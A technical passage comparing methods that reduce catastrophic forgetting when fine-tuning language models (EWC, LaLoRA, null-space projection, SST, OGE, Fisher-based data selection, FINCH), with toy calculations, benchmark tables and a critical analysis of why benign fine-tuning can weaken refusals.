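A developer who wants to fine-tune a model without damaging it can use a training method that limits weight changes along sensitive directions. Some methods penalize movement along these directions, and others remove it from every update. All of them must first estimate which directions are sensitive, and they differ most in how they do this.

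### Penalties weighted by sensitivity

James Kirkpatrick and co-workers introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. Before the new training begins, it estimates the diagonal of the Fisher matrix on old data, which gives one sensitivity Fᵢ for each weight. It then minimizes

new loss + (λ/2) × the sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the original value of weight i and λ sets the strength of the protection. Apart from λ, the penalty is the quadratic formula for the rise in the old loss, with every off-diagonal entry of the matrix set to zero.

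According to *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), EWC's memory use and extra computation per step both grow in proportion to the number of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, EWC has to store 8 billion sensitivities and a copy of the original weights. It also assumes that some old data are available, that the sensitivities stay accurate during training and that interactions between weights don't matter much.

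The two-weight example with eigenvectors at 45 degrees shows what the last assumption can cost. Both diagonal entries of its Hessian are 50.00005.

| Change to the two weights | True rise in old loss | Estimate from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The second change does a million times as much damage as the first, but a diagonal penalty is the same for both, so it cannot identify the combination of weights that can change freely.

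Changing λ doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the new loss is ½(y − 1)², where y is the distance moved along the sloppy direction. With λ = 1, training stops at y = 0.02 and the model learns almost nothing, although moving to y = 1 would raise the old loss by only 0.00005. With λ = 0.001, y reaches 0.95. But a task with the same loss along the stiff direction would also move the weights by 0.95, which would raise the old loss by 45. A penalty that used the whole matrix with λ = 1 would let the first task move the weights by 0.9999 and limit the second to 0.01.

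EWC reduces forgetting, but it can also limit learning. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, where they trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, on 4 billion tokens of medical text. Ordinary training on randomly chosen text lowered the average score on five general benchmarks by 3.5 points, and EWC reduced this drop to 1.4. But the average score on two medical benchmarks rose by 0.2 points with ordinary training and fell by 0.4 with EWC.

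#### LaLoRA

Limiting how many weights can change greatly reduces the computing resources the penalty needs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning, freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where A and B are two narrow matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction has no effect at first.

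In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) apply an EWC-style penalty only to the entries of A and B. They call the method LaLoRA, after the Laplace approximation, which uses curvature to estimate how precisely the data determine each weight. They estimate the sensitivities from the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix.

B starts at zero, so changing A at first has no effect on the output. Every entry of A therefore has an estimated sensitivity of zero, and the penalty acts only on B. Once B has changed, changes to A can alter the output too, but the penalty still doesn't apply to them.

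Sliwa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics problems and measured forgetting on three benchmarks of commonsense and scientific reasoning. They compared LaLoRA with a uniform penalty, which treats all trainable weights as equally sensitive. Each penalty had two settings, one favouring old abilities and one favouring the new task.

| Method | Old benchmarks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
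| LoRA without a penalty | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, favouring old abilities | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Uniform penalty, favouring old abilities | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LaLoRA, favouring the new task | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Uniform penalty, favouring the new task | 63.3% | 24.8% |

When the settings favoured the new task, the two penalties performed about equally well, with differences smaller than the variation between runs. Sensitivity information helped more under strong protection, where the uniform penalty lowered the mathematics score by 6.4 points, compared with 0.8 for LaLoRA.

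LaLoRA mostly changed the weights with low estimated sensitivity and limited changes to the most sensitive tenth, while ordinary LoRA changed all groups more evenly. The team also tried K-FAC, which includes some interactions between weights, but it did no better than the diagonal approximation. They suggest this is partly because K-FAC, when applied to A and B, treats all the low-rank components of the correction alike.

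### Projection into the null space of old inputs

Null-space projection removes the harmful part of each update instead of penalizing it. Suppose that the columns of a matrix X are the signals that enter a layer when the model processes old data. If an update D changes the layer's weights from W to W + D, its outputs on those inputs become

(W + D)X = WX + DX

The outputs therefore stay the same if DX = 0. We can ensure this with a projection matrix P that removes every component along the columns of X, so that PX = 0. Replacing D with DP then gives DPX = 0 for any D.

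For example, suppose a node's two inputs are always equal in the old data, such as (1, 1) or (3, 3). Raising the first weight by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 for (1, 1) and by 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for (3, 3). For a new input of (1, 0), the same weight change alters the output by 0.1, so the node can still learn something about that input. The two-weight example has the same trade-off, and its Hessian would arise in a linear model with two nearly equal inputs.

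This argument holds for changes of any size, unlike the quadratic formula. It also extends to a whole network. If the first layer's outputs stay the same, the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on. When every layer follows the rule, the network's outputs on the collected data do not change, even with nonlinear functions between layers.

The method needs a square matrix for each layer, with one row per input, and an extra matrix multiplication for each update. Its main limitation is that the exact null space can disappear quickly. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 linearly independent signals leave no direction unused, and a language model processes that many tokens in several pages of text. Practical versions therefore use directions in which the old signals are weak but not absent, which makes the guarantee approximate.

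Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026) tested one such version, LoRA-Null, in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*. It starts LoRA's trainable matrices in the approximate null space but doesn't keep them there during training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model kept 85% of its average score on three factual benchmarks with LoRA-Null and 71% with ordinary LoRA. It also did slightly better at mathematics with LoRA-Null. But after fine-tuning on computer code, it kept 92% with LoRA-Null and 94% with ordinary LoRA.

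### Freezing the principal directions

Chavan and colleagues propose subspace tuning (SST), which uses only a model's weights because developers often lack access to its original training data. SST treats the principal directions of each weight matrix as the sensitive ones, partly because reinforcement learning tends to avoid them and to cause less forgetting.

Let the columns of U and V be the k leading left and right singular vectors of the original matrix. SST replaces each update D with

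(I − UU′) D (I − VV′)

The right factor removes any change in how the layer responds to its principal input patterns, and the left factor removes any change to its principal output patterns. The remaining update connects only weak input patterns to weak output patterns, so the k leading components of the singular value decomposition stay exactly the same.

Chavan and colleagues usually protect 99% of the singular directions, which leaves less than 1% of the update's dimensions free. A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 41 unprotected directions on each side, so the update has 41 × 41 = 1,681 free dimensions out of about 16.8 million, or 0.01%. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 12,288 columns has about 0.7% of its dimensions free, because its longer side has many more unprotected directions.

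#### Projecting the final update

The order of the steps matters because Adam gives each weight its own step size. Suppose we project the gradient in the two-weight example and get changes of 0.1 and −0.1. If Adam then halves the second change, the changes become 0.1 and −0.05. These include an equal rise of 0.025 in both weights, which increases the damage from 0.000001 to about 0.06. SST avoids this by projecting the update after Adam has calculated it.

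Chavan and colleagues compared the alternatives by training a model with 500 million parameters on eight short sentence completions. They then measured its loss on four unrelated sentences.

| What the method projects | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences | Share of the weight change in protected directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0 | 98% |
| The gradient | 0.72 | 69% |
| The gradient and the update | 3.28 | 0% |
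| Only the update (SST) | 0.13 | 0% |

Projecting both the gradient and the update kept the change entirely out of the protected directions but did more damage than projecting the gradient alone. Chavan and colleagues attribute the extra damage to badly scaled steps, since Adam had set its step sizes from an incomplete gradient. So even in this small test, avoiding principal directions was not enough to prevent damage.

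#### Results on larger models

The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine. The table shows averages over the four runs. Five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following measure the abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

| Method | New task | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8% | 37.6% |
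| Sculpting | 77.9% | 54.9% |
| OPLoRA | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| SST | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| SST, recomputing the directions every 10 steps | 79.5% | 74.9% |

Sculpting and OPLoRA also protect principal directions, but less completely. Sculpting projects the gradient and blocks only the changes that link principal inputs to principal outputs. OPLoRA's published settings protect 16 to 128 directions per matrix. When Chavan's team raised the number to 99% of the directions, OPLoRA's average score on old abilities rose to about 73%, so much of SST's advantage seems to come from how much it freezes.

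SST with fixed directions scored below the original model on two of the averaged subjects, pathology (77.3% against 78.3%) and medicine (72.4% against 74.8%). Recomputing the directions every 10 steps raised these scores to 82.1% and 76.6%, but scores on old abilities fell to about 72% and 71%. Fixed directions can also become outdated as training changes the weights.

Results were weaker for another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On a task that required using software tools, SST halved the drop in old abilities from 11.3 to 5.6 points. On science, the team loosened the protection to 90% so that the model could learn the task, and the drop was 5.7 points with SST and 5.5 without it.

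The projection adds about 1.5% to the time of each training step. Recomputing the directions every 10 steps brings the total increase to 37.6%, or 4.7% if eight processors share the work. The method adds no overhead when the finished model is in use.

#### Rotation-preserving fine-tuning

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses a penalty instead of a strict projection. With the same U and V, it minimizes

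new loss + λ × the sum of the squared entries of U′(W − W₀)V

where W₀ is the original matrix. The penalty applies only to changes that link principal inputs to principal outputs. A change that links a principal input to a weak output is free, whereas SST would block it. The study protected 768 directions per matrix. Training took 6.0% more processor time than ordinary fine-tuning and about 63% more memory at its peak.

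The study trained three models on mathematics and measured their average change on six mathematics benchmarks and six others.

| Model | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, with penalty | Other benchmarks, ordinary | Other benchmarks, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +8.1 | +8.4 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.3 | +2.7 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.0 | +0.2 | −6.2 | −4.6 |

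The benefits were consistent but small. Ordinary fine-tuning caused no forgetting on average in the Llama model, so there was none to prevent. In the smallest model, about three quarters of the forgetting remained.

#### Principal directions as a proxy

The same study tested how well principal directions match the directions that are sensitive according to the Fisher matrix. For each of many examples, it computed the gradient of a weight matrix and the share of the gradient's squared norm in the block linking the principal inputs to the principal outputs. The average of this share over examples estimates how much of the matrix's total sensitivity lies in that block.

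In the first attention layer of all three models, a block with about 5% of the dimensions contained about 20% of the sensitivity, so its dimensions were on average nearly five times as sensitive as the rest. This supports using principal directions as a rough guide, but about 80% of the sensitivity was still outside the block. The contrast is also small compared with the language-model spectrum described earlier, in which eigenvalues differed by a factor of about a million.

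Kim and colleagues argue that it can be misleading to judge a component's importance from the weights alone, citing work that found basic behaviours in the weaker singular components too. This fits the comparison in which Merullo's team removed weak singular directions instead of low-curvature ones and still erased most of the memorized text. A weak component can matter if inputs often activate it, and how often they do cannot be determined from the weights.

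SST may therefore work for reasons other than the match between principal and sensitive directions. It also leaves each matrix very little room to change, and a random restriction of the same size might preserve some old abilities too. Chavan and colleagues do not report a comparison with such a control.

### Ranking directions by benefit and harm

A direction that is harmless for old tasks can also be useless for the new one, and the methods above do not separate useless directions from useful ones. Kim's team compares a direction's effects on the old and new tasks in a method called optimization in generalized eigenspace (OGE).

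Let X_old and X_new contain the signals that enter a layer on old and new data. For a weight change D, OGE measures the harm by the total squared change in the layer's outputs on old data, the sum of the squared entries of DX_old. It measures the benefit in the same way with DX_new. If D = uv′, the layer responds to the input pattern v by changing its output along u. The size of u then cancels, and the ratio of benefit to harm is

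γ = (v′C_new v) / (v′C_old v)

where C_old = X_old X_old′ and C_new = X_new X_new′. The patterns with the highest ratios are solutions of the generalised eigenvalue problem

C_new v = γ C_old v

Including C_old on the right ranks each pattern by its strength in the new data relative to the old, whereas an ordinary eigenvalue problem would have v alone there. The derivation assumes that C_old has no exact null space, since otherwise some ratios would be infinite.

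OGE rescales the patterns so that a step of a given size changes the old outputs by the same amount along every pattern. It runs Adam in the rescaled coordinates, multiplies each step by γ/(γ + λ), and converts the result back into ordinary weight changes. The following values are for three made-up patterns with λ = 1.

| Pattern | Strength in old data | Strength in new data | Ratio γ | Multiplier |
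|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in both | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Common only in the new data | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Rare in both | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An approximate null-space projection would treat the last two patterns alike, but OGE mostly uses the one that is common in the new data. A second setting can keep every multiplier above a minimum, so no pattern is completely blocked.

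The "benefit" measures only the size of the output change, so a high ratio does not mean that the change improves the new task. The gradient still has to supply the right direction. The measure of harm also ignores how later layers respond, since it corresponds to the input matrix A in K-FAC and leaves out the gradient matrix G.

In the mathematics test on Llama-2, OGE scored 26.3% on the new task, compared with 25.1% for LoRA-Null and 24.5% for ordinary LoRA. Its average on the three factual benchmarks was 104% of the original model's, even though its score on one of them, TriviaQA, fell from 52.5% to 49.2%. Its score on another, WebQuestions, rose from 5.9% to 12.0%. The original score was so low that this gain may partly reflect a better answer format.

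A second test with Qwen3-1.7B covered nine benchmarks of old abilities. The average score was 35.5% before training, 34.6% after ordinary LoRA and 36.5% after OGE. Ordinary LoRA caused little forgetting here, so this was a weak test of how well OGE prevents forgetting. OGE added 1.6% to training time and 14.8% to peak memory, plus a one-time computation to generate text and solve the eigenvalue problem.

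### Choosing data by Fisher information

Developers can also influence the direction of the updates by choosing the training data. Zhao's team does this for continual pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of new text. For each candidate document, the method computes the gradient g and rescales it in two ways:

a = F^(1/2) g and f = F^(−1/2) g

The first enlarges the components along sensitive directions, and the second enlarges those along insensitive ones. The method looks for a set of documents that maximizes

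log det(I + β × the sum of aa′) + α log det(I + γ × the sum of ff′)

where α, β and γ are fixed settings. Each determinant is large when the rescaled gradients are long and point in many different directions, so near-duplicates add little. To keep the cost manageable, the team uses only the diagonal of F for the LoRA weights, compresses the gradients and examines each document once.

With the same 4 billion tokens of medical text as in the EWC test, TinyLlama gained 5.5 points on the medical benchmarks and lost 0.4 points on the general ones. The general loss is an average that includes a drop of 3.1 points on ARC-Easy, a science test, and a gain of 2.7 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Llama-3.1-8B gained 4.4 points on the medical benchmarks and lost 0.1 on the general ones. With replay, a common remedy that mixes general text into the training data, TinyLlama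 lost 0.9 points on the general benchmarks and 2.6 on the medical ones.

It isn't clear why the method works. The quadratic formula suggests avoiding documents with large gradients along sensitive directions, but the first determinant raises their scores. When Zhao and colleagues removed this determinant, the drop in general benchmark scores grew from 0.4 to 5.0 points. They argue that these documents keep the updates in line with existing abilities. But reversing a gradient doesn't change the determinant, so the score can't distinguish a document that supports an ability from one that damages it.

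### A learning rate that follows the loss

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, reduce forgetting without identifying sensitive directions at all. Their method, FINCH, changes only the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step:

η = κ / √L

Here L is the loss on the current batch and κ is a constant. Compared with a batch whose loss is 1, a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate and one with a loss of 0.25 gets double. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss and sets an upper limit on the learning rate.

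The formula comes from a bound on how much one step can raise the old loss:

C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the slopes and curvatures of the network's log-probabilities are limited, the damage depends at most on the length of the step and its square. The length is the learning rate times the length of the gradient. That gradient depends on the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities, which is at most proportional to √L. Setting η proportional to 1/√L therefore makes the bound the same at every step.

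The bound covers the worst possible direction, so the actual damage may be much smaller. It also applies to plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which already rescales the gradient. The main evidence for FINCH is therefore its experimental results.

The team tested Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks: following instructions in Galician, answering chemistry questions and learning facts about invented authors. Across the six combinations of model and task, the average changes on four general benchmarks added up to a loss of 61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH, about 93% less. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on the invented facts.

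| Method | Questions about the new facts | Average change on old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Constantly small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| Uniform penalty | 83.5% | −5.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |

A small learning rate alone did not achieve the same result, because the model then learned much less. The benefit seems to come from using small steps while the loss is high and larger ones later.

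In the 93% figure, gains on some benchmarks offset losses on others. After learning the invented facts, for example, Llama-3-8B lost 4.2 points on one commonsense test, HellaSwag, but gained 2.2 on another, so its average change over the four benchmarks was only −1.2 points. FINCH also protected some abilities less well than others. Qwen3-4B's stated confidence became less accurate after it learned the invented facts, although the decline was about 40% smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning.

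### What sensitivity information adds

Prashant and colleagues did not compare FINCH with SST, LaLoRA or any other method that steers updates by direction, so their experiments do not show which works best. SST reduced forgetting by an even larger percentage than FINCH did, from 43.4 to 1.4 points, but on different models, tasks and benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning also caused far more forgetting in the SST experiments than in the FINCH tests, where it lowered scores by about 10 points on average.

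Part of that damage may come from the learning rate. In the main experiments, Chavan's team used the same learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning and SST. In a further test on finance, they tried three learning rates, and ordinary fine-tuning scored best on the new task at the lowest one. Tuning the learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning could therefore reduce SST's advantage.

Steering by direction can still do something that a learning rate cannot. Suppose that, in the two-weight example, the new loss is

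½(x − 1)² + ½(y − 1)²

where x and y are movements along the stiff and sloppy directions. Any stable learning rate eventually takes the model to x = 1 and y = 1, which raises the old loss by 50. If we block movement along x, the model stops at x = 0 and y = 1. It has learned half as much, measured by the new loss, but the old loss has risen by only 0.00005.

Large networks usually have many weight settings that fit the new data, and the learning rate can affect which one training reaches. FINCH's success suggests that in its six tests, some of these settings preserved most of the old abilities. If a task had no such setting, developers would have to restrict the direction of the weight changes or accept some forgetting. FINCH changes the size of the steps and SST changes their direction, so developers could also try combining them.

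The fairest test of sensitivity information keeps a method the same but treats all directions as equally sensitive, and three of the studies did this. LaLoRA was clearly better than its uniform version only under strong protection. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that the number of protected directions mattered little in the middle of the range, but that protecting too many limited learning of the new task. A uniform penalty on all directions is the extreme case. In Zhao's data selection method, replacing the Fisher values with equal ones reduced the gain on medical benchmarks from 5.5 to 1.5 points and increased forgetting from 0.4 to 2.5. This effect is larger than LaLoRA's, but Zhao's method has the least clear relation to the quadratic formula.

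Chavan and colleagues also compared SST with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's new and original predictions on the finance training text. The average score on old abilities fell from 78.0% to 23.6% without the penalty and to between 10.6% and 23.2% with it, while SST prevented the drop. The penalty therefore did not preserve abilities that the model barely needed for the finance text.

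### When the original data are unavailable

SST, rotation-preserving fine-tuning and FINCH don't need old data, but EWC, LaLoRA, null-space projection, OGE and Zhao's data selection do. Developers who download a model usually don't have that data, so they have to find a substitute to use these methods.

LaLoRA estimated the sensitivities from small samples of the same three benchmarks that measured forgetting, which makes the test easier than real use. When Sliwa and colleagues used only WinoGrande or only ARC, forgetting still fell clearly on all three benchmarks, though using all three worked best. The sensitivities therefore carried over to similar tasks, but the researchers did not test abilities as different as translation or programming.

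Kim's team instead lets a model generate text from an empty prompt and uses that text as a sample of what the model originally learned. They support this with a proof that there exists a sufficiently capable network that closely matches the distribution of its training text, but the proof doesn't establish that any particular model does so.

The experiments gave mixed support for the idea. After training, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 36.5% on old abilities when the method used text from the larger Qwen3-4B, 36.3% when it used an existing set of factual questions, and 36.0% when it used Qwen3-1.7B's own text. The best result therefore required a larger model with similar training data, which may not be available. A limited sample of generated text is also likely to miss rare abilities.

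Another option is to identify, during the original training, which weights can change later. Mashiach, Glickman and Tirer (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Through Plateau Phase Activity Profiling*, track each weight near the end of training, when the loss has almost stopped falling. They multiply each change in the weight by the slope of the loss and treat weights with large, variable products as flexible. Later training changes those weights more than the others.

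Mashiach and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers. The reasoning is doubtful because noise between batches can also keep weights moving along stiff directions. In the earlier example from Song and colleagues, the slope was 10 along the stiff direction and 0.5 along the flat one. With plain gradient descent, the product would be 400 times as large along the stiff direction, so the method would classify that direction as flexible. Mashiach and colleagues rely on momentum, which averages successive gradients, to reduce such noise.

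Sliwa and colleagues propose that developers publish sensitivity estimates along with a model's weights, after checking that the estimates don't reveal private data. Other people could then protect the model's abilities without access to the original text. But estimates with only one value per weight would miss free combinations like the one in the two-weight example.

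## How sensitivity changes as the weights move

If developers published sensitivity estimates with a model, the estimates would describe only the released weights. A Hessian gives the curvature of the loss at one point, and fine-tuning moves the weights away from that point.

### Where the quadratic formula fails

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w⁴. The second derivative, 12w², is zero at the minimum, w = 0, so the quadratic approximation there predicts no rise in loss when w moves. But the loss rises by 0.0001 when w moves to 0.1, and by 1 when w moves to 1. The second derivative grows from 0 to 12 as w moves from 0 to 1.

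The earlier example of a weight w and a scale factor γ behaves like this. If the loss is ½(wγ − 1)² and both start at 1, moving to w = 1 + a and γ = 1 − a gives a product of 1 − a² and a loss of ½a⁴. The loss stays at zero if the weights follow the curve γ = 1/w instead of this straight line.

The formula can also overestimate the damage. The loss x²/(1 + x²) has a curvature of 2 at its minimum but levels off at 1, so at x = 3 the formula predicts a rise of 9 when the true rise is 0.9. When Watts and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 60 million parameters on computer code, the formula usually overestimated the loss on the original kind of text. The gap widened with larger fine-tuning steps and longer pre-training.

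The effect of weight changes on individual facts is harder to predict than their effect on the average loss. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) studied models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each fact, they tracked the margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the strongest alternative. They measured how small weight changes shifted each margin and used the results to predict the effect of other small changes. The predicted and actual shifts had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on the same measurements failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest one they had checked.

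They had more success with an upper limit on the probability that the model forgets a given fact. Let a be the distance of the fact's margin from a boundary near zero, and let R be an upper limit on how far changes in sensitivity during training can shift that margin. The calculation uses a − R as the safe distance. If a = 0.5 and R = 0.2, the safe distance is 0.3, but if R is 0.6 for the same a, there is no guarantee.

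This limit held in all 112 test conditions. A simpler version that assumed constant sensitivity failed in 14, all involving facts where R was at least as large as a. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern after seeing some of the results. Two preregistered follow-up studies were consistent with it, but they produced only three failures. The method requires plain SGD, because under Adam the effect of a weight change stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps.

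### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models whose parameters can change in some ways without changing the predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use it to define a measure that covers losses such as w⁴. Around a minimum, let V(e) be the volume of the region in which the loss stays within e of its lowest value. For small e, and apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases,

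V(e) ∝ e^q

The exponent q is the local learning coefficient.

| Loss near the minimum | Region where the loss is below e | Coefficient q |
|---|---|---|
| 100w² | Width of 0.2√e | 1/2 |
| 0.0001w² | Width of 200√e | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | Width of 2e^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | Area of πe | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | Area proportional to e^(1/4) | 1/4 |

A lower coefficient means the region shrinks more slowly as the tolerance e decreases. Dividing e by 10,000 makes the region 100 times narrower for 100w² but only 10 times narrower for w⁴.

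The coefficient does not change under any smooth, reversible change of parameters, so unlike eigenvalues, it does not depend on the parameters' units. But it also does not distinguish stiff directions from sloppy ones, because every direction with some curvature adds 1/2, whether that curvature is large or tiny.

To estimate the coefficient, Lau's team lets the weights move randomly near their trained values, with a weak pull back towards them. As in Bauer and colleagues' entropy argument, movement along each direction with ordinary curvature raises the loss by T/2 on average, where T sets the strength of the random movement. Movement along a direction in which the loss grows as w⁴ raises it by T/4 on average. Dividing the total average rise by T therefore gives the coefficient. The estimates were accurate for linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which theory gives the true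 values.

In an image classifier, higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered the coefficient and raised test accuracy. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the coefficient to grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. The coefficient is a single number for a whole neighbourhood, so developers cannot use it to decide which directions to protect.

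### Why harmless fine-tuning might weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can weaken the refusals. This is surprising if refusals depend on only a few sensitive directions. If 1,000 out of a billion directions were sensitive, about a millionth of a random weight change's squared length would lie along them.

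*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning can start perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then curve into them. Its theory has three conditions.

1. The Fisher matrix for the refusals has a few large eigenvalues, and the others add up to almost nothing.
2. At the start, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component along the sensitive directions.
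3. As the weights follow this gradient, it turns towards the sensitive directions at a rate above some minimum. The paper calls this curvature coupling.

The first two conditions may rarely hold together. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites analyses in which safety-related directions overlapped substantially with directions that matter for general usefulness. Training on an ordinary task would then probably move the weights along some sensitive directions from the first step.

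#### A toy model of the fourth-power law

Let f be a weight that the new task needs and s a weight that the refusals depend on. Both start at 0.

fine-tuning loss = −f − 0.1fs

old loss = 50s²

The slope of the fine-tuning loss along s is −0.1f, which is zero at the start, so training at first changes only f. At time t, meaning the step size times the number of steps, f is about t. By then s is growing at a rate of about 0.1t, so it has reached about 0.05t². The old loss is therefore about

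50 × (0.05t²)² = 0.125t⁴

| Time t | s | Old loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. The old loss in this example is exactly quadratic, so this fourth-power growth comes from the curved path of the weights, not the shape of the loss.

Springer and colleagues offer this law as an explanation for safety failures that seem sudden. However, this damage starts more slowly than damage from direct overlap. If the new task pushed s at a constant rate of 0.1 from the beginning, the old loss would be 0.5t², which is larger than 0.125t⁴ until t = 2.

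#### A gap in the proof

The general proof subtracts an error term that can grow as t³, which exceeds t⁴ when t is small. If the error term were 0.1t³, the guaranteed damage would be 0.125t⁴ − 0.1t³, which is negative until t = 0.8. The proof therefore does not establish the law for the start of training, where the law is supposed to apply.

The missing terms can matter. Suppose we change the old loss to

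50(s − 0.05f²)²

All three conditions still hold at the start, and the coupling is the same. But the old loss is lowest along the curve s = 0.05f², which is almost exactly the path training takes. At t = 2 the old loss is about 0.0002 instead of 2. The sensitive direction rotates as the weights move along this curve. An appendix to the paper extends the law to rotating directions, but only if the rotation is weak compared with the coupling, which rules out this example.

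### Whether projection protects only at the start

Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates away from sensitive directions gives only temporary protection, but their theorem is about training without any projection. In the first toy example, removing the s component from every update keeps s at zero, so the old loss never rises, however strong the coupling is. SST projects every update in this way. The criticism fits LoRA-Null better, which restricts only the starting point.

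A fixed projection can still fail if the developer missed some sensitive directions or if the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move. In the second toy example, the sensitive direction starts along s and tilts as f grows. Blocking changes to s then causes the damage, because s must change as f grows for the weights to stay on the curve.

| Training method | Old loss at t = 2, first toy | Old loss at t = 2, second toy |
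|---|---|---|
| No projection | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Block s at every step | 0 | 2 |
| Block the current sensitive direction at every step | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes very small steps. Springer and colleagues note that a projection can keep working if developers continually update it. The practical question is therefore how much the directions rotate, especially for methods with a fixed reference. For example, *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) calculates the safety directions of guard models (classifiers that detect harmful text) only once, before fine-tuning.

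### Tests on two language models

Springer's team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven data sets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests, and another language model rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
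| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

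Earlier researchers had selected the 100 Alpaca instructions in the fifth row because they predicted from the gradients that these would weaken an older Llama model's refusals. The paper reports that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA runs left Llama at 1.10, no worse than before. Fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, however, seriously damaged Qwen.

To measure sensitivity, the team took gradients from 100 safe responses, compressed each to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and used them to estimate a Fisher matrix F for each weight matrix. The eigenvalues of F fell steeply, which they take as support for the first condition. But with one gradient per response, 100 responses can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so some concentration was inevitable.

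They then calculated an overlap score, d′Fd, for each final weight change d, which is twice the rise in loss that the quadratic formula predicts. After full fine-tuning, the bad-advice and openly harmful data sets had clearly higher scores than the harmless ones. The selected Alpaca instructions damaged refusals, but their scores were not clearly different from those of harmless data. The team suggests that random projection added noise or that the Alpaca data were too varied.

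With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new leading directions to the weight matrices, making the original Fisher matrix a less reliable guide. They present the score as a way to predict risk before deployment, but a developer can compute it only after training the model, because it requires the finished weight change.

The team did not measure fourth-power growth in any of these experiments, because they compared finished models and did not track the old loss during training. A direct test would compare the rise in the old loss at times t and 2t. The theory predicts a ratio of 16, but the ratio would be 4 if training moved the weights in sensitive directions from the start. The team also did not measure the coupling, because that would have taken too much compute. A high overlap score therefore cannot show whether the weights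 moved in sensitive directions from the start or curved into them later.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) defines two quantities that could help test whether sensitivity changes as the weights move. One is the change in a safety score for a small step in a fixed direction from the original weights. The other is the change in the score per unit of movement in the same direction during fine-tuning. If they differ, the effect of the direction depends on where the weights have already moved.

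### How much sensitive directions rotate

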